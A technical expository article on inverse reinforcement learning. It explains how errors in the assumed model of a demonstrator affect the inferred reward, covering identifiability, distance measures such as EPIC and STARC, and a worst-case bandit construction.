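# How small errors in a model of the demonstrator affect the reward inferred from behaviour

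## What does reward inference assume about the demonstrator?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants, expressed as a reward function, from what the agent does. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each thing that can happen. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their purchases, and in 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer could recover an optimal controller's cost function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the machine-learning version in 2000.

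People use reward inference for two purposes. Some want a machine to copy a skill, such as driving, that is easier to demonstrate than to describe. They need the inferred reward only to produce good behaviour, so it matters little whether the demonstrator had that reward in mind. Others want to know what a person values so that a machine can pursue it in situations the person never demonstrated, and they need the inferred reward itself to be accurate.

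### From reward to policy and back

The setting for reward inference is nearly always a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent acting step by step in an uncertain world. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A starting distribution gives the probability that the agent begins in each state. The reward function $R(s,a,s')$ gives the reward for each step, and the discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

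A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right],$$

and an optimal policy makes this as large as possible. One more quantity comes up constantly. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, so it scores each action with all its consequences included.

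In the inverse problem, a demonstrator (the person or agent under observation) has a reward function and follows a policy that somehow results from it. The learner, meaning whoever or whatever does the inferring, observes the policy and tries to infer the reward. The learner can estimate the policy simply by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, because with enough observations these frequencies converge to the true probabilities (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*). Inferring the reward from the policy is harder, because the learner needs a rule that connects the two. That rule is the demonstrator model, a function that takes in any reward function and returns the policy that a demonstrator with that reward would follow.

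### The three usual models

Most algorithms use one of three demonstrator models, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats as the standard set. The oldest is exact optimality, in which the demonstrator takes only actions that maximise $Q^*(s,a)$.

Under Boltzmann rationality, better actions are exponentially more likely:

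$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliable the demonstrator is. The demonstrator's choices are close to random when $\beta$ is near zero and approach optimality as $\beta$ grows.

The maximum causal entropy model also produces noisy choices, but it derives the noise from a goal. Entropy, $H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, measures how random a choice is: zero for a certain choice, $\log 2$ for a fair coin. The demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy,

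$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\Big)\right],$$

where the entropy weight $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth in units of reward. The solution has the same exponential form as before, $\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(Q^S(s,a)/\alpha\big)$, with a "soft" score in place of $Q^*$:

$$Q^S(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^S(s',a')/\alpha\big)\right].$$

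The soft score is higher for actions that lead to states with many acceptable options. Take a two-step problem without discounting. Action $a$ leads to a state where one of ten further actions gives a reward of 1 and the other nine give −100. Action $b$ leads to a state where all ten give 0.9. A Boltzmann demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ picks $a$ about 52 percent of the time, because its best available reward is slightly higher. A maximum causal entropy demonstrator with $\alpha = 1$ picks $b$ about 90 percent of the time, because every action in the second state is acceptable. Skalse and Abate give a more everyday example, a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections that could be missed. The two noisily rational models therefore make the same predictions when the demonstrator makes only one choice, but can differ on which action is most likely when further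 choices follow.

The word "causal" matters too, because an earlier version of the model applied the entropy bonus to whole trajectories, including the parts determined by chance. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives an example of how this fails in a random environment. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe path, or try a shortcut that reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Under the trajectory version, the agent can in effect choose the lucky outcome for a fixed penalty of $\log 2$, and with a low enough discount rate it prefers the shortcut, even though the safe path always has the higher expected return.

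### Fitting a reward by maximum likelihood

With a model in hand, the learner usually writes the reward as a function of some parameters $\theta$ and picks the parameters under which the recorded behaviour is most probable. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, write this as

$$\tilde\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log \tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t; \theta),$$

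where the pairs $(s_t,a_t)$ are the recorded states and actions and $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed demonstrator model.

With the maximum causal entropy model, the learner guesses a reward, works out how the model demonstrator would behave under it, and compares that behaviour with the real demonstrator's. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as distance travelled or collisions, the learner raises the weight of each feature that the real demonstrator accumulates more of than the model demonstrator does, lowers the others, and repeats until the totals match. Gleave and Toyer prove that this feature matching is equivalent to maximum likelihood, because both change the weights in the same direction.

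If the demonstrator is assumed to be exactly optimal, any mistake has probability zero under the true reward, so a single one can rule that reward out. A noisily rational model gives every action some probability, so an occasional mistake can be explained as chance. Bayesian inference is an alternative that keeps a distribution over rewards instead of one best estimate, but Gleave and Toyer found that it had worked only in fairly simple environments. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches maximum likelihood on a maximum entropy model as a response to the fact that infinitely many rewards can explain the same expert behaviour.

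The smallest possible example has one state and two actions, A and B. Whatever the demonstrator picks, the world returns to the same state, so the future is identical either way and only the immediate rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$ can make a difference. The maximum causal entropy model then gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \exp\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\alpha}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_A - r_B = \alpha \log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}.$$

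The inferred difference in reward is the log-odds of the choice times the entropy weight $\alpha$. Suppose the demonstrator picks A over B in 75 of 100 trials. The log-likelihood, $75\log p + 25\log(1-p)$, peaks at $p = 0.75$, so with $\alpha = 1$ the inferred reward for A is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ higher than for B. The difference rises to 2.20 at 90 trials in 100 and to 4.60 at 99. If the demonstrator picks A in all 100 trials, no finite difference maximises the likelihood, because a larger difference always fits slightly better.

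The same data imply a different reward when the model changes. With $\alpha = 2$, the 75 choices of A imply a reward difference of 2.20. Under exact optimality they imply a difference of zero, because a perfect optimiser chooses both actions only when they are equally good. The learner cannot tell from the hundred choices alone which model is right.

### What one environment leaves open

Even a correct demonstrator model does not determine the reward uniquely. In the two-action example, the learner can infer only the difference $r_A - r_B$, because adding 5 to both rewards does not change the demonstrator's choices. Larger problems have more of this ambiguity, and it takes two forms.

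Potential shaping picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, a "potential", and changes the reward to

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If an agent moves between a hall with potential 0 and a kitchen with potential 10, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the potential adds 9 to the reward for entering the kitchen and subtracts 10 for leaving it and 1 for each step spent staying there. Although the new reward looks like a different set of wants, an agent in the kitchen loses 10 in total whether it leaves for good or stays for ever, because losing 1 per step also adds up to 10 after discounting. In general, the added terms cancel along any path until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on the starting state and is out of the agent's control. The same cancellation in the formulas for $Q^*$ and $Q^S$ lowers the score of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$. Since the exponential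 formulas depend only on differences between scores in one state, the policy does not change.

Successor redistribution shifts reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the expected value fixed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R_1(s,a,s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,s')\big] \quad\text{for all } s, a.$$

If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 for those states give the action the same score as rewards of 10 and −8. The score depends only on the average reward, which is 1 in both cases.

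Skalse and Abate prove that this is the full extent of the ambiguity for the two noisily rational models: two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann policy, or the same maximum causal entropy policy, exactly when they differ by potential shaping and successor redistribution. (Exact optimality leaves a larger set of candidates, which needs separate treatment.) More data from the same environment cannot help, because the rival rewards assign the same probability to every possible record of behaviour. Cao and colleagues give a quick way to see that something must be missing. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find, if the reward depends only on state and action. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $n$ unknowns, one per state, and they show that any choice of $v$ in

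$$R(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}\tau(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

gives a reward that fits the policy perfectly.

None of this does harm as long as the learner uses the reward in the environment where it was inferred. Two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant, so the same behaviour is optimal under every candidate. In a different environment, the candidates can value the same action differently. For example, if two next states are equally likely, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 10 and −8. If the odds change from 50:50 to 90:10, the first pair still averages 1, but the second averages 8.2.

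Observing the same demonstrator in several environments can reduce the number of rewards that fit its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner free to choose the transition dynamics can reconstruct the reward as fully as is theoretically possible after a small, logarithmic number of experiments. Cao and colleagues show that two environments, or two discount rates, are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if their effects differ enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes "differ enough" precise with a necessary and sufficient condition on the rank of a matrix. Cao and colleagues also warn that the answer is stable only if the resulting system of equations is well conditioned. All of these results assume that the demonstrator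 model is correct.

### Why the model is never quite right

The assumed model of the demonstrator is never correct, at least for people. Hong and colleagues list some known departures from it: people overweight the near future, are too optimistic about their chances, and treat losses and gains differently. A person who steers a robot arm with an unfamiliar joystick also makes errors unrelated to where they want the arm to go. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) cites work by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. Nobody expects a complete account of how wants turn into actions soon, because it would settle much of cognitive science.

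Random noise is a poor model of habits and biases because they produce the same mistakes repeatedly. Suppose a driver prefers one road by 1 unit of reward but takes another, slower road every day because of a mistaken belief about traffic. A noisily rational model with $\alpha = 1$ gives this mistake a 27 percent chance on any one day, but a chance of only about 4 in a trillion for twenty days in a row, so the learner will conclude that the driver prefers the slower road. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes the general point that repeated mistakes of this kind distort the inference. Researchers have responded with models that include particular biases, such as a steeper discount on the near future or an aversion to risk, which reduce the error but do not remove it.

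Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a learner cannot infer both the reward and the demonstrator model from behaviour without further assumptions. They call the rule from reward to policy a "planner". For any policy and any reward, some planner connects them, such as one that ignores its input and always returns that policy, so behaviour alone rules out no reward. Preferring simple explanations does not help either. An agent that wants nothing and just happens to act this way is a very simple explanation, and so is an agent that greedily maximises a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does. If a sensible planner and reward fit the behaviour, so does the pair with both reversed, which describes an agent that wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. This pair is almost exactly as simple, and in the two-action example it would turn 1.10 into −1.10. Observing the agent in more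 environments does not necessarily distinguish between these explanations. The learner needs what they call normative assumptions, about what counts as a reasonable want or a reasonable mistake, and no amount of observation can supply those. Their measure of simplicity depends on the choice of programming language, and they argue but do not prove that sensible explanations are complex. Neither limitation affects the proof that behaviour alone rules out no reward.

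### Does a small error stay small?

The learner must therefore choose a demonstrator model in advance, even though that model will be somewhat wrong. Write $f$ for the assumed model, $g$ for the rule the demonstrator really follows, and $R^*$ for the true reward. The learner observes the policy $g(R^*)$ and infers a reward $\hat R$ such that $f(\hat R) = g(R^*)$. If $f$ and $g$ are close, are $\hat R$ and $R^*$ close? If so, each improvement in the demonstrator model also improves the inferred reward. Otherwise, a model can do very well on every behavioural test and still produce an inferred reward that misrepresents what the person wants.

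Even with only two actions, the same small error in the model can change the inferred reward by very different amounts. Suppose the demonstrator has a habit, missing from the model, that makes them choose A one percentage point more often. If they would otherwise choose A 50 percent of the time, the inferred difference in reward between the actions changes by 0.04. If they would otherwise choose A 98.9 percent of the time, the difference changes by 2.41. In the second case the learner still correctly concludes that A is better, so whether 2.41 is a large error depends on how one measures the distance between rewards.

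Results on this question are either worst-case or average-case claims, which are easy to confuse. A worst-case claim is that, however small an error you allow in the model, some demonstrator within that margin leads the learner to infer a reward far from the true one. One such demonstrator is enough to prove the claim, and it may be constructed for the proof. An average-case claim bounds the learner's expected error over typical data, usually under extra conditions on the demonstrator. Hong and colleagues prove one of each. For the worst-case theorem, they fix a dataset and construct a demonstrator that is very close to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. For the average-case theorem, they fix the demonstrator, average over the datasets it would produce, and bound the expected error by a multiple of the model error. The two theorems are consistent because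 the constructed demonstrator violates the conditions of the average-case theorem.

The worst case can occur without unlucky data. Skalse and Abate work in the limit of infinite data, where the learner knows the policy exactly, so any failure comes from the demonstrator model alone. A worst-case theorem of this kind shows that a small model error is not enough by itself to guarantee an accurate reward, but it does not show how likely failure is. The average-case theorem does not quite show this either, because it averages over data from one demonstrator and not over the demonstrators a learner might meet. Experiments are needed to find out how often real people resemble the constructed demonstrators.

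## How is the size of an error measured?

The model error is measured as a distance between policies, and the reward error as a distance between rewards. Whether reward inference counts as sensitive or stable depends on which distances are chosen. Researchers have made both choices differently, which partly explains why their conclusions sound so far apart.

### Distance between policies

Hong and colleagues measure model error with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the demonstrator chooses actions with probabilities $p(a)$ and the model predicts $q(a)$, the divergence is

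$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the two-action example, the habit makes the demonstrator choose A one percentage point more often than the model predicts. If the model predicts 50 percent and the truth is 51, the divergence is 0.0002. If the model predicts 98.9 percent and the truth is 99.9, it is 0.0077, about 38 times as much, because the true probability of B is 0.1 percent instead of the predicted 1.1.

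The order of $p$ and $q$ matters. If the demonstrator sometimes takes an action that the model rules out, the divergence is infinite. If the model gives a 10 percent chance to an action that the demonstrator never takes, the divergence is only about 0.11. Hong and colleagues put the demonstrator first because the data come from it.

This formula covers one state and one reward, and a demonstrator model makes predictions for many. Hong and colleagues combine them in two ways. The worst-case policy divergence is the largest value over all states $s$ and all reward parameters $\theta$:

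$$d^{\,\mathrm{wc}}(\pi^*,\tilde\pi) = \sup_{\theta}\,\sup_{s}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta)\big).$$

The weighted policy divergence looks only at the true parameters $\theta^*$ and averages over states according to how often the demonstrator visits them, a distribution written $w^*$:

$$d^{\,\mathrm{w}}(\pi^*,\tilde\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim w^*}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

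Suppose a model matches the demonstrator exactly except in one state, where the divergence is 0.5, and the demonstrator spends 1 percent of the time there. The worst-case divergence is 0.5 and the weighted divergence is 0.005. The weighted divergence can never exceed the worst-case divergence.

A negative result is stronger when the worst-case model error is tiny, because the inference then fails even though the model is nearly right in every state and for every reward. A positive result, which bounds the reward error by a multiple of the model error, is stronger with the weighted divergence, because this gives a smaller model error and so a tighter bound. Hong and colleagues use each measure where it makes their theorem harder to prove. However, nobody can compute the weighted divergence outside experiments in which the true reward is known, because it depends on $\theta^*$, which the learner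 is trying to find.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) accept almost any measure of distance between policies and consider the Euclidean distance between action probabilities adequate. They are much stricter about the measure of distance between rewards.

### The trouble with comparing parameters

Hong and colleagues measure the reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters, $\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2$. They considered judging the inferred reward by the behaviour it leads to, but in some new environments a slight difference between two rewards causes a large difference in performance. They argue that one cannot bound the loss of performance without knowing the new environment, so they compare the rewards directly.

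Parameter distance is simple, but it can be a poor measure of how differently two rewards rank policies. Let $R$ give 1 for action A and 0 for action B. The reward $100R$ ranks all policies exactly as $R$ does, yet the squared distance between the two rewards is 9,801. The squared distance between $0.01R$ and $-0.01R$ is only 0.0004, although they rank all policies in opposite orders. Potential shaping, like positive scaling, can change the parameters by any amount without changing the ranking.

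A learner could remove the scale problem by fixing the length of $\theta$ in advance. In a noisily rational model, however, the length expresses how consistent the choices are. With a fixed length, the learner cannot fit both a demonstrator who picks A 75 percent of the time and one who picks it 99 percent of the time unless it also adjusts the entropy weight. To deal with shaping, Hong and colleagues assume that a unique $\theta^*$ fits the data best. They call this assumption strong, treat the ambiguity of rewards as a separate problem, and suggest that later work use a better measure of similarity between rewards.

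Optimising a policy for the inferred reward and scoring it under the true reward is not a good substitute either. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out that this takes a lot of computation and that a bad score may come from the optimiser rather than the inferred reward. A good score can also hide an error in the inferred reward. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learner infers that they prefer A to C and C to B. The optimised policy correctly picks A, so the error doesn't show until A becomes unavailable and the policy picks C instead of B.

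### The STARC distance

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for "standardised reward comparison", defines a family of distances between rewards. The distance between two rewards is zero if they rank policies the same way. Skalse and Abate use one member of the family, which takes three steps to compute.

The calculation first removes the effects of potential shaping and successor redistribution by replacing each reward $R$ with a reward $c(R)$. Among all the rewards that differ from $R$ only in these ways, $c(R)$ is the unique one whose list of values has the smallest Euclidean length. All these rewards have the same $c(R)$, so the differences between them disappear. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, $c(R)$ has $n(k-1)$ degrees of freedom, the same as the number of independent probabilities in a policy.

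Next comes scale. Dividing by the length gives $s(R) = c(R)/\|c(R)\|_2$, which has length 1. The exception is a trivial reward, one that values all policies equally; its $c(R)$ is zero and stays zero. The final step is to take half the Euclidean distance,

$$d^{\,\mathrm{STARC}}(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac12\,\|s(R_1)-s(R_2)\|_2 ,$$

where the factor of one half keeps the result between 0 and 1.

With a single state, shaping can only add the same constant to every action's reward, so $c(R)$ is the reward minus its average. The reward (1, 0) for actions A and B becomes (0.5, −0.5), and normalisation turns this into (0.71, −0.71). Every reward that favours A gives the same result, so the change of 2.41 in the inferred difference in the two-action example has a STARC distance of zero. The table compares the two measures on some one-state examples.

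| Rewards compared | Squared parameter distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (100, 0) | 9,801 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (6, 5) | 50 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.5 |
| (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) | 0.0004 | 1 |

For two non-trivial rewards, the distance equals $\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is now the angle between $c(R_1)$ and $c(R_2)$. The rewards rank policies identically when the angle is zero and in the opposite order when it is 180 degrees. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between unrelated, roughly perpendicular rewards, but their formula gives 0.71 for a right angle. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees and is also the distance from any non-trivial reward to a trivial one.

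*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a demonstrator who is more or less random than the model assumes as one who follows the model exactly but has a rescaled reward. STARC ignores scale, so it counts no error in this case. But the rescaling matters if someone later adds the inferred reward to something else, such as an entropy bonus or another person's reward, because it changes how much each part contributes to the total.

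### What a STARC distance guarantees

The case for STARC rests on regret, the true value lost by following the inferred reward. Suppose the inferred reward $R_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, so that $J_2(\pi_2)\ge J_2(\pi_1)$. Switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ then looks harmless, but it may lose value under the true reward $R_1$. A distance $d$ is sound if some constant $U$ limits this loss for every such pair of policies and all rewards:

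$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\; U\cdot\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the best and worst achievable values, so the bound limits the loss as a fraction of that difference.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound. If two standardised rewards differ by at most $x$ at each step, the value of any policy differs by at most $u = x/(1-\gamma)$, because the discounts $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. For the standardised rewards this gives

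$$J_1(\pi_1)\;\le\; J_2(\pi_1)+u\;\le\; J_2(\pi_2)+u\;\le\; J_1(\pi_2)+2u ,$$

so the switch loses at most $2u$. To return to the original scale, multiply by the length of $c(R_1)$, which is at most a constant times the gap between the best and worst values.

A distance is complete if the loss also has a lower bound. There must be a constant $L > 0$ such that, for any two rewards, there is a pair of policies for which the switch loses at least $L$ times the same gap times $d(R_1,R_2)$. Two trivial rewards must also be at distance zero. Without the lower bound, two rewards could be far apart and still be harmless substitutes for each other.

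Geometry explains why STARC distances are complete. A policy can be described by the expected discounted number of times it makes each possible transition. Its value is the sum of each count multiplied by that transition's reward, so a reward acts as a direction in the space of counts, and a policy is worth more the further it lies in that direction. The achievable lists of counts form a solid shape with flat sides. If the true and inferred rewards point in different directions, one can move inside this shape at right angles to the inferred reward so that the true value falls while the inferred value stays constant. The true value falls faster the larger the angle between the two rewards, up to 90 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees, moving directly against the true reward raises the inferred value.

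A true reward of (2, 1, 0) and an inferred reward of (2, 0, 1) for actions A, B and C show how strict this standard is. A is the best action under both, so optimising the inferred reward loses no true reward. But "A half the time, B half the time" and "always C" both earn 1 per step under the inferred reward, while they earn 1.5 and 0 under the true reward. Switching from the first to the second therefore loses 75 percent of the true reward's full range of 2. A fairly large STARC distance means that some switch like this, which does not lower the inferred reward, loses a lot of true reward, but the optimal policy for the inferred reward may still be good. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is strong and that a weaker one might permit more lenient distances. This distinction disappears at a distance of 1, where the best policy under the inferred reward is the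 worst under the true reward.

Any two distances that are sound and complete agree up to constant factors, so choosing another such distance would change the numerical thresholds in the later theorems but could not turn a reward error that stays large into one that shrinks to zero. The constants $U$ and $L$ depend on the transition function and the discount rate, so a distance of 0.1 can mean more regret in one environment than in another.

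### Why EPIC does not work here

EPIC, short for "equivalent-policy invariant comparison", is the earlier distance that Gleave and colleagues introduced. It removes potential shaping by adjusting each reward with averages over randomly drawn states and actions:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are independent draws from fixed distributions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance.

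EPIC does not use the transition function, because Gleave and colleagues wanted to allow for transitions that are impossible in training but may be possible where the reward is eventually used. But whether two rewards differ only by successor redistribution depends on the transition probabilities, so EPIC cannot remove such differences. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 1,000 and −998 for these states average 1, and swapping them gives a second reward with the same average. If the two values become more extreme while their average and the rewards of the other actions stay fixed, the correlation between the original and swapped rewards approaches −1 and the EPIC distance approaches 1, although the two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and Abate show that this can happen from any starting reward. Noisily rational models each give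 the same policy for both rewards, as does exact optimality, so under EPIC even a perfectly correct model would appear to leave almost the largest possible error.

EPIC has an upper bound on regret, but the bound grows with the overall size of the reward's values rather than with the gap between the best and worst policies. In the example above, the rewards can be enormous while the choice of policy makes hardly any difference, so the bound is almost uninformative. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete in their sense. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, and rewards depend only on states, all policies are equally good and no reward can cause any regret. STARC avoids this objection by fixing the environment, but a small distance in one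 environment then does not guarantee low regret in another. Judging a reward for use in a new environment requires computing the distance with that environment's transition function.

On randomly generated problems, EPIC does much better than its worst case suggests. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They measured regret between optimal policies only, and its correlation with distance was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same norms. STARC becomes harder to compute in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, sampling noise produced an estimated distance of 0.90, on a scale that runs to 2, for two rewards whose true distance was zero. The estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order. Later work on reward distances has often kept EPIC's focus on shaping. For example, *Reward Distance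 Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes invariance to shaping as crucial for comparing rewards directly.

### When a model counts as robust

With a distance $d$ between rewards and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, Skalse and Abate can say exactly when a wrong model is good enough. As before, $f$ is the assumed model and $g$ the rule that the demonstrator really follows. They call $f$ $\varepsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

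1. Whenever $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are at most $\varepsilon$ apart.
2. Whenever $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are at most $\varepsilon$ apart.
3. Every policy that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can produce.
4. $f$ and $g$ are not the same function.

The first and most important condition is that any reward that explains the observed policy under the assumed model lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward. The requirement that $f$ can produce every policy of $g$ ensures that at least one such explanation exists. For instance, if a learner expects a single fixed action in each state, no reward can explain a demonstrator who picks A 75 percent of the time. The last condition only ensures that the assumed model is in fact misspecified.

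The condition that mentions only $f$ is less obvious, since the demonstrator follows $g$. It requires the reward to be nearly identifiable even when the model is exactly right. Skalse and Abate justify it with four rewards, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are close, $R_3$ and $R_4$ are close, and the two pairs are far apart. The model $f$ gives $R_2$ and $R_3$ the same policy, so a learner could confuse two very different rewards even if $f$ were correct. The real demonstrator never produces that policy, because $g$ maps $R_1$ and $R_2$ to the policy that $f$ assigns to $R_1$, and $R_3$ and $R_4$ to the policy that $f$ assigns to $R_4$. Every inferred reward is then close to the true one, but only because the demonstrator's errors happen to avoid the ambiguous policy, and Skalse and Abate did not want to call that robustness.

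Because of this condition, the choice of distance can determine whether a model of the demonstrator passes even when the model is correct. Under STARC, the noisily rational models pass with $\varepsilon = 0$ in the environment where the learner observes the behaviour, because rewards that produce the same policy also rank all policies identically. Under EPIC, they fail for every $\varepsilon$ below 1. Under parameter distance, they fail for every $\varepsilon$ if the learner considers all reward functions, because shaping can move a reward arbitrarily far without changing the policy. Hong and colleagues avoid this failure only by assuming a unique best-fitting reward. A model that assumes exact optimality fails even under STARC when $\varepsilon$ is small, except in the smallest environments.

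The definition also limits how ambiguous the demonstrator's true rule can be. If the model $f$ is $\varepsilon$-robust to misspecification with the true rule $g$, any two rewards that lead to the same policy under $g$ are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Skalse and Abate prove this with the triangle inequality. Some reward $R_3$ produces the same policy under $f$, and both rewards lie within $\varepsilon$ of $R_3$. A wrong model therefore cannot reliably recover the reward if very different rewards would lead the demonstrator to behave the same way.

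These conditions set a worst-case standard, but Skalse and Abate soften it by letting them apply only to a restricted set of rewards, such as simple ones. If the true reward belongs to the set with 95 percent probability, and the learner always picks an explanation from the set when one exists, then robustness on the set guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with at least 95 percent probability. This guarantee depends on the prior knowledge used to choose the set.

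## Can a nearly correct model give a completely wrong reward?

It can, if someone may choose the demonstrator after seeing the data. Hong and colleagues prove this for continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any dataset and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, they construct a demonstrator whose worst-case policy divergence from the model is below $\varepsilon$, and yet

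$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|_2^2 \;>\; \tfrac12 \sup_{\theta,\theta'} \|\theta-\theta'\|_2^2 .$$

The right-hand side is half the squared distance between the two most different sets of reward parameters that the learner considers.

An unlucky dataset can mislead even a learner with a correct model. To exclude this, the theorem assumes that every recorded action is the demonstrator's most likely action under the true reward. It also assumes that $\theta^*$ is the value a learner with the correct model would infer from the same data. The theorem therefore compares two learners who reach very different conclusions from identical data, using almost identical models.

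### One observation in a bandit

Their example is a bandit, a decision problem with a single state. The action is a number $a$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r(a;\theta) = a^{\theta}(1-a)^{1-\theta}, \qquad 0<\theta<1 .$$

The reward is close to $a$ when $\theta$ is near 1, so high actions are best, and close to $1-a$ when $\theta$ is near 0, so low actions are best. The assumed model is Boltzmann-rational, with a probability density over actions proportional to $\exp(r(a;\theta))$.

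Suppose the learner records one action, 0.99. The model's density at 0.99 rises steadily with $\theta$, so the learner infers a $\theta$ near 1. Hong and colleagues use an action of exactly 1, but at that action the reward is 0 for every $\theta$ below 1, and the best fit is $\theta = 0.5$.

Now let the demonstrator follow the model exactly, with one exception. If $\theta$ is below 0.001, they are three times as likely as the model predicts to choose an action within 0.0005 of 0.99. The density at 0.99 is then:

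| | $\theta$ near 0 | $\theta = 0.5$ | $\theta$ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed model | 0.59 | 0.74 | 1.57 |
| True demonstrator | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.57 |

A learner who knew about the exception would infer a $\theta$ near 0 from the same action. For a demonstrator with such a $\theta$, the density outside the spike peaks at 1.58, for actions near 0. The spike is slightly higher, so 0.99 counts as a most likely action.

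The exception hardly affects the model error. With $\theta$ near 0, the model gives the narrow interval a probability of 0.00059, and the demonstrator chooses it with probability 0.00176. Tripling the density there adds 0.00118 to the total probability, so the whole density must shrink by a factor of 1.00118 to compensate. The KL divergence is therefore

$$0.00176 \times \log 3 \;-\; \log 1.00118 \;\approx\; 0.00076 .$$

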